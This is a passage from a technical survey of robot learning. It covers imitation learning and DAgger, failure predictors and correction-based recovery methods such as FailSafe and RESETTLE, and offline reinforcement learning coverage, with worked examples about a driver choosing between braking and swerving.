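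Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how quickly this can get worse. Suppose an imitator picks the wrong action in one of every thousand states that its teacher visits. If mistakes never led anywhere unfamiliar, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average in 100 steps. If every action after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is about 4.9, and in 200 steps it is about 19. Doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the number of mistakes. The general bound is

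J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost of an episode, π* is the teacher's policy, T is the number of steps, ε is the imitator's error rate in the teacher's states, and no step costs more than 1. This is a worst case, but some problems do show the quadratic growth.

### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is to collect the teacher's answers in the states that the learner reaches. Their method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), works as follows:

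1. The teacher performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy controls the robot. The teacher may share control in early rounds, when the policy would otherwise wander into irrelevant states.
3. For every state visited, the teacher gives the action it would have taken.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
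5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, the program keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

In a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier imitation methods. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a version of DAgger for dynamics models, whose errors also build up when they predict many steps ahead.

The bound for a policy that has learned to copy the teacher in its own states is

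J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Here ε is the error rate in the learner's states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, then J is the probability of a crash and u is a difference between two action risks. Swerving instead of braking in A gives a difference of 0.6. With u = 0.6, an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps adds at most 6 percentage points to the teacher's crash rate. If the teacher could nearly always rescue the car and u were 0.05, the same error rate would add at most half a percentage point. Learning from corrections therefore works best where mistakes are reversible, and it can't help after a mistake that leads straight to a dead end.

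### Using a failure predictor to ask for help

Giving an answer for every state takes a person a lot of work, so many later versions collect corrections only at certain moments. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes versions in which the operator decides when to take over from versions in which the robot requests help. The robot may request help because it is uncertain, the situation is new, or the predicted risk is high.

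This makes a failure predictor useful without requiring it to choose an action, because the teacher chooses one whenever the predictor raises an alarm. Suppose the car records what the instructor does each time the coin-flipping driver's alarm hands over control. A policy trained on those records brakes in A and swerves in B on its own, and keeps the crash rate at the 32% achieved with the instructor. The alarm never goes off in E, where the risk is only 0.1, so the instructor never demonstrates an action there and the policy still flips a coin. The policy's input must also show the lorry and the blocked lane. If only the instructor can see them, the records contain contradictory actions for what looks like the same situation.

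A policy that learns the response also avoids the cycle in which retraining silenced a working alarm and the crashes came back. Once the policy brakes in A on its own, it no longer depends on the alarm there, as long as the old corrections stay in the training data.

Recova applies the idea to real robots. A vision-language model monitors the task and, when it detects an error, outputs a remedy, such as pushing down a ring that has caught on top of a peg. A separate recovery policy carries out the remedy if it has been trained to do so. Otherwise a person demonstrates it, and the demonstration goes into the next round of training. Across four tasks, these rounds raised the average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%, and using the recovery skills as well raised it to 87.5%. On one task, the rate of human intervention fell from 87.5% in the first round to zero in the fourth. The training data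 also included the robot's own successes and human demonstrations of the ordinary task, so the corrections may account for only part of the improvement.

### FailSafe: making errors on purpose

A simulator can produce errors and corrections without a human teacher. Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, did this for a robot arm that picks up, pushes and stacks cubes. (They and others in this field call a missed grasp a failure. It is only an error in the sense used here if the robot can still finish the task.)

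1. A motion planner moves the arm through a series of positions that completes the task.
2. The program shifts or rotates one of those positions, or freezes the arm for a while. It keeps the run only if the task then fails.
3. It picks a point on the faulty path and a point on the correct path. The movement from one to the other is a candidate correction.
4. It moves the arm to the faulty point, applies the correction and continues with the original plan. It keeps the correction only if the task succeeds.

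This produced about 131,000 errors paired with corrections, and the researchers added about 56,000 examples without errors. They used the data to train a vision-language model that takes recent images as input and outputs whether something is going wrong, what kind of error it is and which movement to make.

The check in step 4 shows that the correction doesn't prevent success, but not that the correction was needed. After the correction, the planner goes to the proper position for that stage, which it would probably have reached from the faulty point anyway.

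In the tests, the trained model worked alongside three VLAs, which had learned only from correct demonstrations. Every ten steps it checked for an error and, if it detected one, moved the arm before returning control to the VLA.

| VLA | Alone | With FailSafe's model | Extra successes in 75 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 14.7% | 37.3% | 17 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.7% | 98.7% | 6 |
| π0-FAST | 78.7% | 82.7% | 3 |

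OpenVLA improved a lot but still failed in most runs. The three extra successes for π0-FAST all came from the pushing task and could be luck. The model also helped OpenVLA-OFT with objects new to the model, raising its average from 53.3% to 70.7%. Some of the useful interventions freed a stuck arm, which a random nudge might also have done, but the only comparison was with the unaided VLAs.

In a separate test, the model correctly judged whether an error was present in 91% of cases, compared with 70% for GPT-4o, which was given only instructions and an example. About 76% of the test cases contained an error, so answering "error" every time would have beaten GPT-4o. The model's corrections only roughly matched the recorded direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.65 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). They still helped, because several different movements can rescue the same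 attempt.

FailSafe covers errors in the arm's movement but does not yet handle errors that change the objects, such as knocking over a cup.

### Carrying on after a missed grasp

In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected errors that robot models made on their own. They ran six models on simulated household tasks, found the points where attempts went wrong, and turned these points into 2,178 starting situations from which a robot could still finish the task.

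In one case, the robot fails to pick up a black bowl but still moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate. In another, it keeps reaching for a moka pot that has fallen on its side as if the pot were upright. The policy has not learned to check whether the last action worked before starting the next.

Success depended heavily on what the recovery required. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57% of situations where it only had to repeat the action, but in 4% of those where it first had to clear something out of the way. On the longest list of tasks, all six models scored zero when they had to clear something first. Some figures may be unreliable, because OpenVLA-OFT and another model, π0, have identical scores in seven of the 16 categories.

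Four people then recorded 3,184 recoveries by remote control, and the researchers trained two of the models on these recoveries and the ordinary demonstrations. The table shows results averaged over four groups of tasks.

| Model | Training data | Ordinary tasks | Recovery situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | Demonstrations | 86.5% | 17.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Demonstrations and recoveries | 87.2% | 21.2% |
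| OpenVLA-OFT | Demonstrations | 97.1% | 23.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Demonstrations and recoveries | 96.6% | 25.4% |

(The paper's text gives 20.8% instead of 23.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, which doesn't match its own results for the four groups.)

Training on the recoveries helped a little when the robot started from an error, but hardly changed its success on ordinary tasks, where it makes its own errors. OpenVLA-OFT had almost no room to improve on ordinary tasks, but GR00T did have room. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy also has to recognise an error as it happens, which a demonstration that begins after the error doesn't teach. The recoveries started from errors made by several models, not from errors collected over repeated rounds from the model being trained, so this was not a full test of DAgger.

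Recovery was more successful when the robot carried out fewer actions before looking at the scene again. The paper also reports that giving the models earlier images improved recovery, but those models had also trained on the recoveries. Adding the images to training on the recoveries alone raised OpenVLA-OFT from 25.4% to 26.8% but lowered GR00T from 21.2% to 18.9%.

### RESETTLE: borrowing a correction from a demonstration

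*RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy unchanged and looks up corrections while the robot works. The method suits policies that turn random numbers into actions. At each decision, the policy generates two action sequences from the same images but different random numbers. The system intervenes if the two sequences differ by more than a threshold at two decisions in a row. The threshold is set so that the difference exceeds it at only 5% of decisions on the training data.

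The system then searches successful demonstrations of the same task for the moment that looks most like the present one. It moves the arm one step towards its position in that moment of the demonstration, with a small adjustment for differences between the scenes, and returns control to the policy. The policy doesn't learn from the correction, so the system has to repeat the search if the problem recurs.

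On 10,030 simulated cases with altered conditions, RESETTLE raised the success rates of three policies from 49.3% to 58.0%, from 70.0% to 73.7%, and from 80.2% to 84.6%. Most of the benefit came when the arm started in an unusual position. In those cases, the success rate of QwenPI, the best of the three policies, rose from 61.0% to 82.4%, while it rose by at most 4.2 points under any other kind of change. This makes sense because moving the arm towards a familiar position directly undoes the disturbance. In 20 trials of each of four tasks on a real arm, QwenPI's average score rose from 66.7% to 78.8%, and another policy's rose from 86.3% to 92.9%.

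Disagreement was a useful but imperfect warning of failure. For QwenPI, it raised an alarm by exceeding the threshold twice in a row in 78% to 100% of failed attempts and 9% to 43% of successful ones, depending on the type of change. For SmolVLA, on a different set of tasks, the rates were only 24% and 8%. The QwenPI figures conflict with the recorded interventions. With noisy images, 43% of successful attempts raised an alarm, yet the full system intervened in only 8% of all attempts, supposedly at the same threshold. These rates should be similar, because the first alarm comes before any intervention.

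Disagreement measures how undecided the policy is, not the risk. A driver who always swerves in A shows no disagreement, although braking would lower the risk by 0.6. The coin-flipping driver disagrees half the time even in C, where the choice makes no difference. RESETTLE likewise missed attempts in which the policy consistently put butter outside the basket or picked up the wrong object.

### Bad corrections and conflicting corrections

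A policy trained by imitation also learns its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher always brakes, the policy learns to brake in B, where braking carries a risk of 0.7. DAgger's bound compares the learner with the teacher, so it does not rule out mistakes they share. RECAP can also learn from bad corrections, because it labels every human correction positive.

One solution is to check a correction's result before training on it, as FailSafe does. Recova also checks its robots' own recoveries and keeps only those that leave the scene ready for another attempt. Luck can still make a single check misleading, as it can with RECAP's labels. For example, if half of the recorded corrections in B are braking, then braking still makes up a quarter of the corrections that avoid a crash. Repeating each correction several times would help, as would using a critic that has learned the average outcome.

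Averaging two good corrections can also produce a bad one, for example when one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right. Flow policies avoid this by steering to one side, and RESETTLE's lookup avoids it by copying a single moment from one demonstration.

A policy that chooses a new action at every step may start going left and then switch to going right. Committing to a longer sequence of actions prevents this, although the LIBERO-Recover results suggest that long sequences make recovery harder. RESETTLE could also wrongly treat two equally good options as a sign of trouble, because the two samples would disagree.

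### What an intervention leaves unknown

When an instructor grabs the wheel, nobody sees what the driver's action would have led to. In E, stopping the driver from swerving prevents a crash only one time in five. In C, taking over doesn't change the risk. Counting every intervention as a prevented crash would therefore overstate both the danger and the instructor's usefulness.

Plain imitation trains the policy to brake, whether or not swerving would have been worse. That question matters if training also treats swerving as a bad example. It can be answered in a simulator by restoring the state and trying both actions. Liu and colleagues did something similar with one failed attempt to stack bowls, restarting the policy from states saved every 20 steps. The policy could still complete the task from the states before the error, but not from those after it.

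A real robot can't return to the moment before a person took over, so evidence about what would have happened without the intervention has to come from similar states where nobody intervened. Those cases are probably milder, since people take over when things look worst. The sepsis records have the same bias, because sicker patients received stronger treatment.

### Corrections that come too late

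If the teacher corrects the robot only after it has dropped the bowl, the policy learns to pick the bowl up again but not to grip it properly. Similarly, a correction in D is useless because both actions there have a risk of 0.9. The driver needed the correction at the junction, before taking the road to D.

In the original DAgger, the teacher also labels the states before a mistake with the correct action, so the policy can learn to avoid the mistake. Collecting only interventions loses those labels. FailSafe partly restores this information by starting its corrections at the tenth step of a faulty movement, before the task has failed. Recova excludes failed segments from training, which stops the policy from copying mistakes but doesn't teach it to avoid them.

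A program could instead treat the actions just before an intervention as negative examples and train the policy to make them less likely. However, it is hard to tell which action was wrong. A robot that acts 20 times a second takes 40 actions in the two seconds before an intervention, and there may be only one wrong action among them. Penalising all 40 would discourage many good actions, unless enough successful attempts contain the same actions to outweigh the penalty.

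A more precise method is to count each intervention as a failure and train a predictor of state risk on those labels. The change in predicted risk then indicates where the trouble began. Taking the road to D would raise the predicted risk sharply, while braking or swerving once there would not, so the choice of road would count as the mistake. However, the predictor would learn when this particular teacher tends to step in. If a nervous teacher always took over in C, the predictor would assign C the same risk as a certain crash.

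## The data and training each approach requires

Training a predictor of state risk requires data on which states a driver passed through and whether each trip ended in a crash. The other approaches also require data on what the driver or a teacher did, and most need examples of actions that a sensible driver rarely takes.

| Approach | Labels | States and actions the data must include | Failures needed | New interaction | Computed when acting |
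|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State predictor with a fixed response | Outcome of each episode | States where the alarm should work; no actions | Enough to estimate each state's risk | None until behaviour changes | One risk, compared with a threshold |
| State predictor with a dynamics model | Outcomes for the predictor, next states for the model | Every action to compare, and the states it leads to | Enough for the predictor; none for the model | None if the records cover the actions | Next states and their risks for every action |
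| Action-value function | Action taken, with the next state or outcome | Every action to compare, in every kind of state | Enough to compare the actions | None if the records cover the actions | A score for each candidate action |
| Policy trained from changes in risk | Outcomes for the predictor, actions and next states for the policy | Good and bad actions, and the states they lead to | Enough for the predictor | New data after each update for policy gradients; optional for advantage labels | The policy's action |
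| Policy trained from corrections | The teacher's action | States the learner reaches by mistake, with a good action in each | None if the teacher knows what to do | Usually, with the teacher present | The policy's action |

In the first and last rows, a designer chooses the response or a teacher demonstrates it. The three approaches in between have to learn the effects of actions from data, so they need more varied records.

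A policy trained from changes in risk needs risk estimates during training, but not when it acts. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, make a similar point about value estimates in policy gradient methods generally. Even the simplest such method scores an action by the total reward that followed, which is a single-sample estimate of the action's value, and discards that estimate after the update.

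They also recommend studying such methods on more than single-decision problems. In a single-decision problem, such as the driver's table, the immediate reward and the long-run value are the same. In a longer task, the action that causes a crash may come many steps before it, so learning usually takes more data than the driver's example suggests.

### How many visits does a comparison take?

Suppose that in a new situation braking has a crash risk of 0.10 and swerving 0.12. The coin-flipping driver's state risk is then 0.11. The number of visits needed to estimate a risk p to within a margin d is

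n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. With p = 0.11 and d = 0.02, this gives about 940 visits. They should come from separate episodes, since two visits in the same episode share an outcome.

To find out which action is safer, the program has to tell 0.10 and 0.12 apart. The number of trials of each action is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

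Here 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is about 3,800 trials of each action, or eight times as many visits as were needed to estimate the state risk.

Most drivers don't flip coins. If the driver swerves in a fraction f of the visits, the total number of visits is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/(1 − f) + p₂(1 − p₂)/f] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

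with p₁ for braking and p₂ for swerving. If f is 1%, N is about 209,000, and only about 2,090 of those visits include a swerve. The state risk for this driver still needs fewer than 900 visits. A predictor can therefore pass every test of its accuracy long before the same records show which action is better.

Comparing two actions can take less data than estimating the state's risk if the actions' risks are far enough apart. In situation A, where the risks are 0.1 and 0.7, the formula gives about seven trials of each action, though it is only approximate for so few trials. Estimating the state risk there to within 0.02 takes about 2,300 visits.

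A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so it can't count visits to a single state and has to generalise by fitting one function to many states. If the difference between braking and swerving is the same at 100 junctions, the program can pool their records and needs about 2,090 visits to each junction instead of 209,000.

Pooling states works only if they are alike in the ways the function assumes. Suppose the function can't distinguish state A from state B, and the two appear equally often in the records. Braking and swerving then both have an average risk of 0.4, so the program treats them as equally risky. Collecting more data only makes the program's estimates of those averages more certain.

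### Coverage and identification

A standard measure of coverage compares the data with what the best policy would do. Let d*(s,a) be the share of its time that the best policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ(s,a) the share of the data with that state and action. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, use the smallest number C* for which

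d*(s,a) / μ(s,a) ≤ C* for every state and action.

C* is 1 for data from the best policy. It is 2 for the coin-flipping driver, because the best policy always brakes in A and the driver brakes there only half the time. It would be 100 for a driver who brakes there in 1% of visits, and infinite for one who never does.

Learning from a fixed dataset is possible if C* is finite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a bound on the number of samples needed that is proportional to |S|H²C*/ε², where |S| is the number of states, H the number of steps and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. The bound for data from a driver who brakes in A 1% of the time is therefore 50 times the bound for the coin-flipper's data.

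Some datasets still allow a guaranteed improvement on the old policy when C* is infinite. The survey's claim that no algorithm can guarantee one holds only in the worst case. For example, if a driver flips a coin in A to D but always swerves in E, C* is infinite because the best policy brakes in E. The records still show which action is safer in A and B, and using them cuts the crash rate from 46% to 34%. The further cut to 30% can't be learned from these records because they include no braking in E.

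A stricter condition, all-policy coverage, requires the ratio to stay bounded for every policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this condition often too restrictive in practice and describes later methods that need coverage of only one good policy. The difference matters when the records come from a perfect driver. They have the best possible C*, but they contain no wrong actions, so a program can't learn from them why the right actions are right. It can still do well on them by copying the driver or by assuming that any missing action is dangerous, which has the same effect here, but both strategies depend on the driver being good.

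Now take a driver who always swerves in A. The records correctly give a state risk of 0.7. Braking might have a risk of 0.1 or 0.9, and the driver would produce exactly the same records either way. No method can tell these two possibilities apart from the records alone, however many there are. Statisticians say that the risk of braking is not identified. To rule this out, they assume positivity, also called overlap, which *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2023) states for two treatments as

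c < Pr(A = 1 | X) < 1 − c, for some c > 0.

For the driver, X is the state and A = 1 means braking, so in every state the probabilities of braking and swerving must each be at least some fixed positive number.

A neural network will output a risk even for an action that never appears in the data. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) points out that trusting this output is a strong assumption that can't be checked with the data. The paper assumes only that outcomes change smoothly, and calculates a range. In the steering example, the largest recorded angle is 10 degrees, where the risk is 0.1. If the risk changes by at most 0.06 per degree, it lies between 0 and 0.22 at 12 degrees. This assumption would fail if the car suddenly skidded at 11 degrees.

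Recording more about each situation reduces confounding, as when the records distinguish D from E, but *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) notes that it also makes overlap harder to achieve. If the records included everything the driver reacts to, each state would contain only one action. Leaving out the states without overlap makes the remaining estimates more stable, but as *DOLCE* (2025) notes, it changes the population they describe.

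Even when old records include every action a new policy might take, rare actions make the policy difficult to evaluate. Suppose the records come from a driver who swerves 1% of the time, and we want to estimate the crash rate of one who swerves 50% of the time. Reweighting the records gives each swerve a weight of 0.5/0.01, or 50, so three swerves in a row get a combined weight of 125,000. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes the alternative, a fitted model of outcomes, as more stable but sensitive to wrong assumptions. It advises treating agreement between the two methods only as a useful check, because they may share the same faulty assumption.

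Generalisation also requires more here than in ordinary prediction. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), a guide to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, supervised learning works if the data cover the input features and the function can represent the right answer. Those conditions aren't enough for offline reinforcement learning, even if the function can represent the value of every policy. All-policy coverage with Bellman completeness is one combination that works. Bellman completeness means that the function can represent the training targets computed from any of its possible estimates. Without it, bootstrapping can pass an error from one round of training to the next.

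### Rare failures and safe exploration

When failures are rare, the precision of a risk estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures the data contain. A program needs about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, failures to estimate a small risk to within 20% of its value with 95% confidence. If one visit in 10,000 ends in a crash, collecting 96 failures takes nearly a million visits. Distinguishing an action with a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one with a risk of 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 trials of each. After a thousand visits without a crash, the program can conclude only that the risk is probably below 0.3%.

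A program that explores can collect the missing trials, but some of them end in crashes. If the crash risk is 0.10 for braking and 0.12 for swerving, the coin-flipping comparison causes about 77 more crashes than braking every time. Swerving in only 1% of visits reduces the extra crashes to about 42, but the comparison then takes 27 times as many visits.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, try to make practice safer by collecting failures beforehand. Their method, FARL, trains on demonstrations of ordinary attempts, recoveries from near-failures, and failures. A dynamics model learns to predict failures a few steps ahead, and a recovery policy learns from the recoveries. While the robot practises, the recovery policy takes over from the task policy when the model predicts a failure, as in Recovery RL.

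In simulation, FARL used 20 ordinary attempts and 120 recoveries per task, but 20,000 to 200,000 sequences with failures. These failures were generated by adding noise to the actions of a partly trained policy, so that they would resemble failures likely to occur in practice. Over a million steps of practice on each of four tasks, FARL had 44% fewer episodes with a failure, on average, than the same learner without protection. It still failed in 879 to 3,393 episodes per task.

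Replacing the look-ahead with an action-value critic like Recovery RL's increased failures on all four tasks, by 14% to 92%, although the 14% increase is well within the variation between runs. Replacing the recovery policy with a planner also increased failures. In Recovery RL's block-lifting tests, planning had done better than a learned recovery policy, but that policy was trained without human or scripted recoveries to imitate.

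On a real robot arm, people needed 30 to 60 minutes per task to record all three kinds of demonstration, which included deliberately steering the arm into failures. Failures during 50 episodes of practice then fell by an average of 73% across three tasks. In one task, the robot pushed an object that the researchers treated as fragile, though it was not. Recording deliberate failures would be much less practical with real glass, and even less so with cars or patients.

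A simulator avoids this problem and can also reduce the number of trials needed, because it can restore a state and try both actions under the same conditions, such as the same grip and the same movements by other cars. Suppose swerving leads to a crash whenever braking does, and also in another 2% of all cases. About 385 pairs of trials are then enough to detect the difference, instead of 3,800 separate trials of each action. This is the best case, and the saving shrinks as the two actions' outcomes become less closely related.

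But those trials measure the risks in the simulator. If the simulator underestimates the risk of swerving by 0.03, the estimated risk is 0.09 and the actions are ranked in the wrong order. More simulated trials can't correct that error. The real-robot tests of FARL used failures recorded on the real arm, so they don't show whether simulated failures would have been good enough.

### When should value-based learning beat imitation?

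If good demonstrations are available, it may be simpler to copy them than to learn values. Kumar and colleagues compare the two by bounding how far each falls short of the best policy when an episode's total reward is at most 1. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

- imitation: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N
- conservative value-based learning: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

With 100 states, an H of 100 and a million recorded steps (N), |S|H/N is 0.01. For data from the best policy, C* is 1, so the bound is 0.01 for imitation and 0.11 for value-based learning. If C* rises to just 1.01, the bound for imitation rises to 0.51, while the bound for value-based learning stays at about 0.11. More data can't remove the first term for imitation, because even a perfect copy of an imperfect driver repeats the driver's mistakes.

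Even with good demonstrations, value-based learning can outperform imitation if only a few states are critical. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if many of its actions are nearly as good as the best one. For example, a robot can approach a cup from many directions, but it has to be careful when it closes its gripper. In non-critical states, a value-based learner can use rewards to find any good action, while an imitator has to learn the particular one that the expert chose. This advantage disappears when every state is critical, as on a path beside a cliff.

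For the driver, A and B are critical. Although D is very dangerous, neither it nor C is critical, because a mistake in copying the expert there does not make the outcome worse.

The proof assumes that any policy spends at most 1/H of its time in critical states. It also assumes that the data contain every action in every state some minimum number of times. Records from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state don't meet the second condition, so the result applies to demonstrations with some variation.

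The experiments included three simulated grasping tasks with rewards only for success. The value-based method was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the scores of actions missing from the data. The tuned version adjusts the training using only the recorded data. The datasets for each task were the same size, and the noisy ones included failed attempts.

| Task | Imitation, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
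|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| Close one drawer, open another, grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Move an object, open a drawer, grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

The noisy data made a much larger difference than the choice between imitation and CQL on expert data. Park and colleagues later found, similarly, that broad data can be worth more than expert data. On expert data in other environments, tuned CQL was sometimes no better than imitation. In a large maze, for example, it never succeeded, while imitation succeeded 5% of the time.

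Kumar and colleagues expect value-based learning with noisy data to have a larger advantage over imitation on longer tasks, partly because an imitator's mistakes add up. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites worst-case results in which imitation needs a number of demonstrations proportional to H²/ε, while learning from corrections needs a number proportional to H/ε. Here H is the number of steps in the task and ε is the allowed error, so the difference is a hundredfold for a task of 100 steps.

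Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the difference can disappear. They assume an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, and an imitator that uses the same parameters at every step and is able to represent the expert exactly. The imitator's shortfall is then at most about

R log|Π| / n,

where R is the range of total rewards, |Π| the number of policies it could learn and n the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. The proof bounds the chance that the imitator departs from the expert at any point in the episode, instead of adding up a separate chance of error at each step. With R = 1, a million possible policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the bound is about 0.014 whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

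In tests on a walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall didn't grow with task length. Corrections can't improve the worst-case guarantee in this setting, though the researchers think corrections probably help in practice. The guarantee only compares the imitator with its expert, so it doesn't rule out a value-based learner that outperforms both.

Real teachers may not meet these assumptions. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built simulated tasks with scripted demonstrations that resemble human ones. On two tasks, policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely, even with an unlimited supply of new demonstrations, while policies that committed to 25 steps at a time did much better. This may be because the teacher's next action depends on its earlier actions, which the current state doesn't show. In another test, training on 50,000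 demonstrations gave slightly worse results than training on 10,000 from the same source. Simple visit counts can't explain either result.

Recent comparisons on nearly expert robot data don't show a clear advantage for value-based learning. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that in an earlier study, robomimic, human demonstrations were enough to solve tasks that the reinforcement learning methods could not. *MAC-v2* (2026) presents a method that learns action values using a dynamics model, then ranks proposals from an imitation policy. On ten long household tasks, this method and imitation each succeeded 80% of the time, and two other value-based methods scored 77% and 78%. On a harder assembly task, the method scored 72% and imitation scored 68%, but imitation's results varied by 21 points between runs.

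The paper explains the household-task results by noting that nearly all the demonstrations did the same thing, so the proposals differed little. This also fits the coverage condition in Kumar and colleagues' proof. Grasping may have few critical states, but a value-based learner can't use them if the data rarely include other actions there.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, recommends imitation as the first baseline for any offline method. If a more complex method can't beat imitation, the data may lack the necessary information or the value estimates may be overfitted. Counting how often different actions occur in similar states would help tell these causes apart.

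### Reinforcement learning as classification

Ordinary imitation treats every wrong action as equally bad. Suppose two policies each choose wrongly 10% of the time across the driver's five equally common situations. One errs in half its visits to situation A, which raises the crash rate by 6 percentage points, while the other departs from the expert in half its visits to situation C and causes no extra crashes.

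Langford and Zadrozny turn reinforcement learning into a series of classification problems that take these costs into account. Each example consists of everything observed so far, and its possible labels are the actions. The penalty for a wrong label is the reward it would lose. For a task with T steps, their reduction works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to choose the best first action, assuming that an optimal policy takes all the later ones.
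2. Let that classifier take the first action, and train a second classifier for the situations that follow, again assuming optimal actions afterwards.
3. Continue in the same way until there is a classifier for every step.

Each classifier trains on the situations that the earlier classifiers produce, including those that follow their mistakes. This allows the total shortfall to equal the sum of the shortfalls at each step. Training in the opposite order would be less reliable, because a wrong first action could lead to situations the later classifiers had never trained on. The result doesn't depend on the number of states, and it holds even if the current observation leaves out important information.

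The difficulty is getting the labels, because they require knowledge of what would happen after each action if an optimal policy then took over. Langford and Zadrozny discuss four kinds of access that could provide it:

- An expert can answer questions about the best action. The work is proportional to mT²|A|, where m is the number of examples per step and |A| the number of actions. With 100 examples, 50 steps and two actions, this comes to 500,000.
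- A reset returns the system to its starting state, as when a vacuuming robot always starts from the same place.
- A homing policy brings the system approximately back to the start, which allows it to practise repeatedly without an exact reset.
- A generative model, usually a simulator, takes any state and action and returns a possible next state and reward. A program can use it to search for nearly optimal actions, but a full search takes an extreme amount of computing. The classifiers can store the results in a form that is quick to use.

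A driver's old records provide none of these. They contain one action for each visit, followed by whatever that driver did next.
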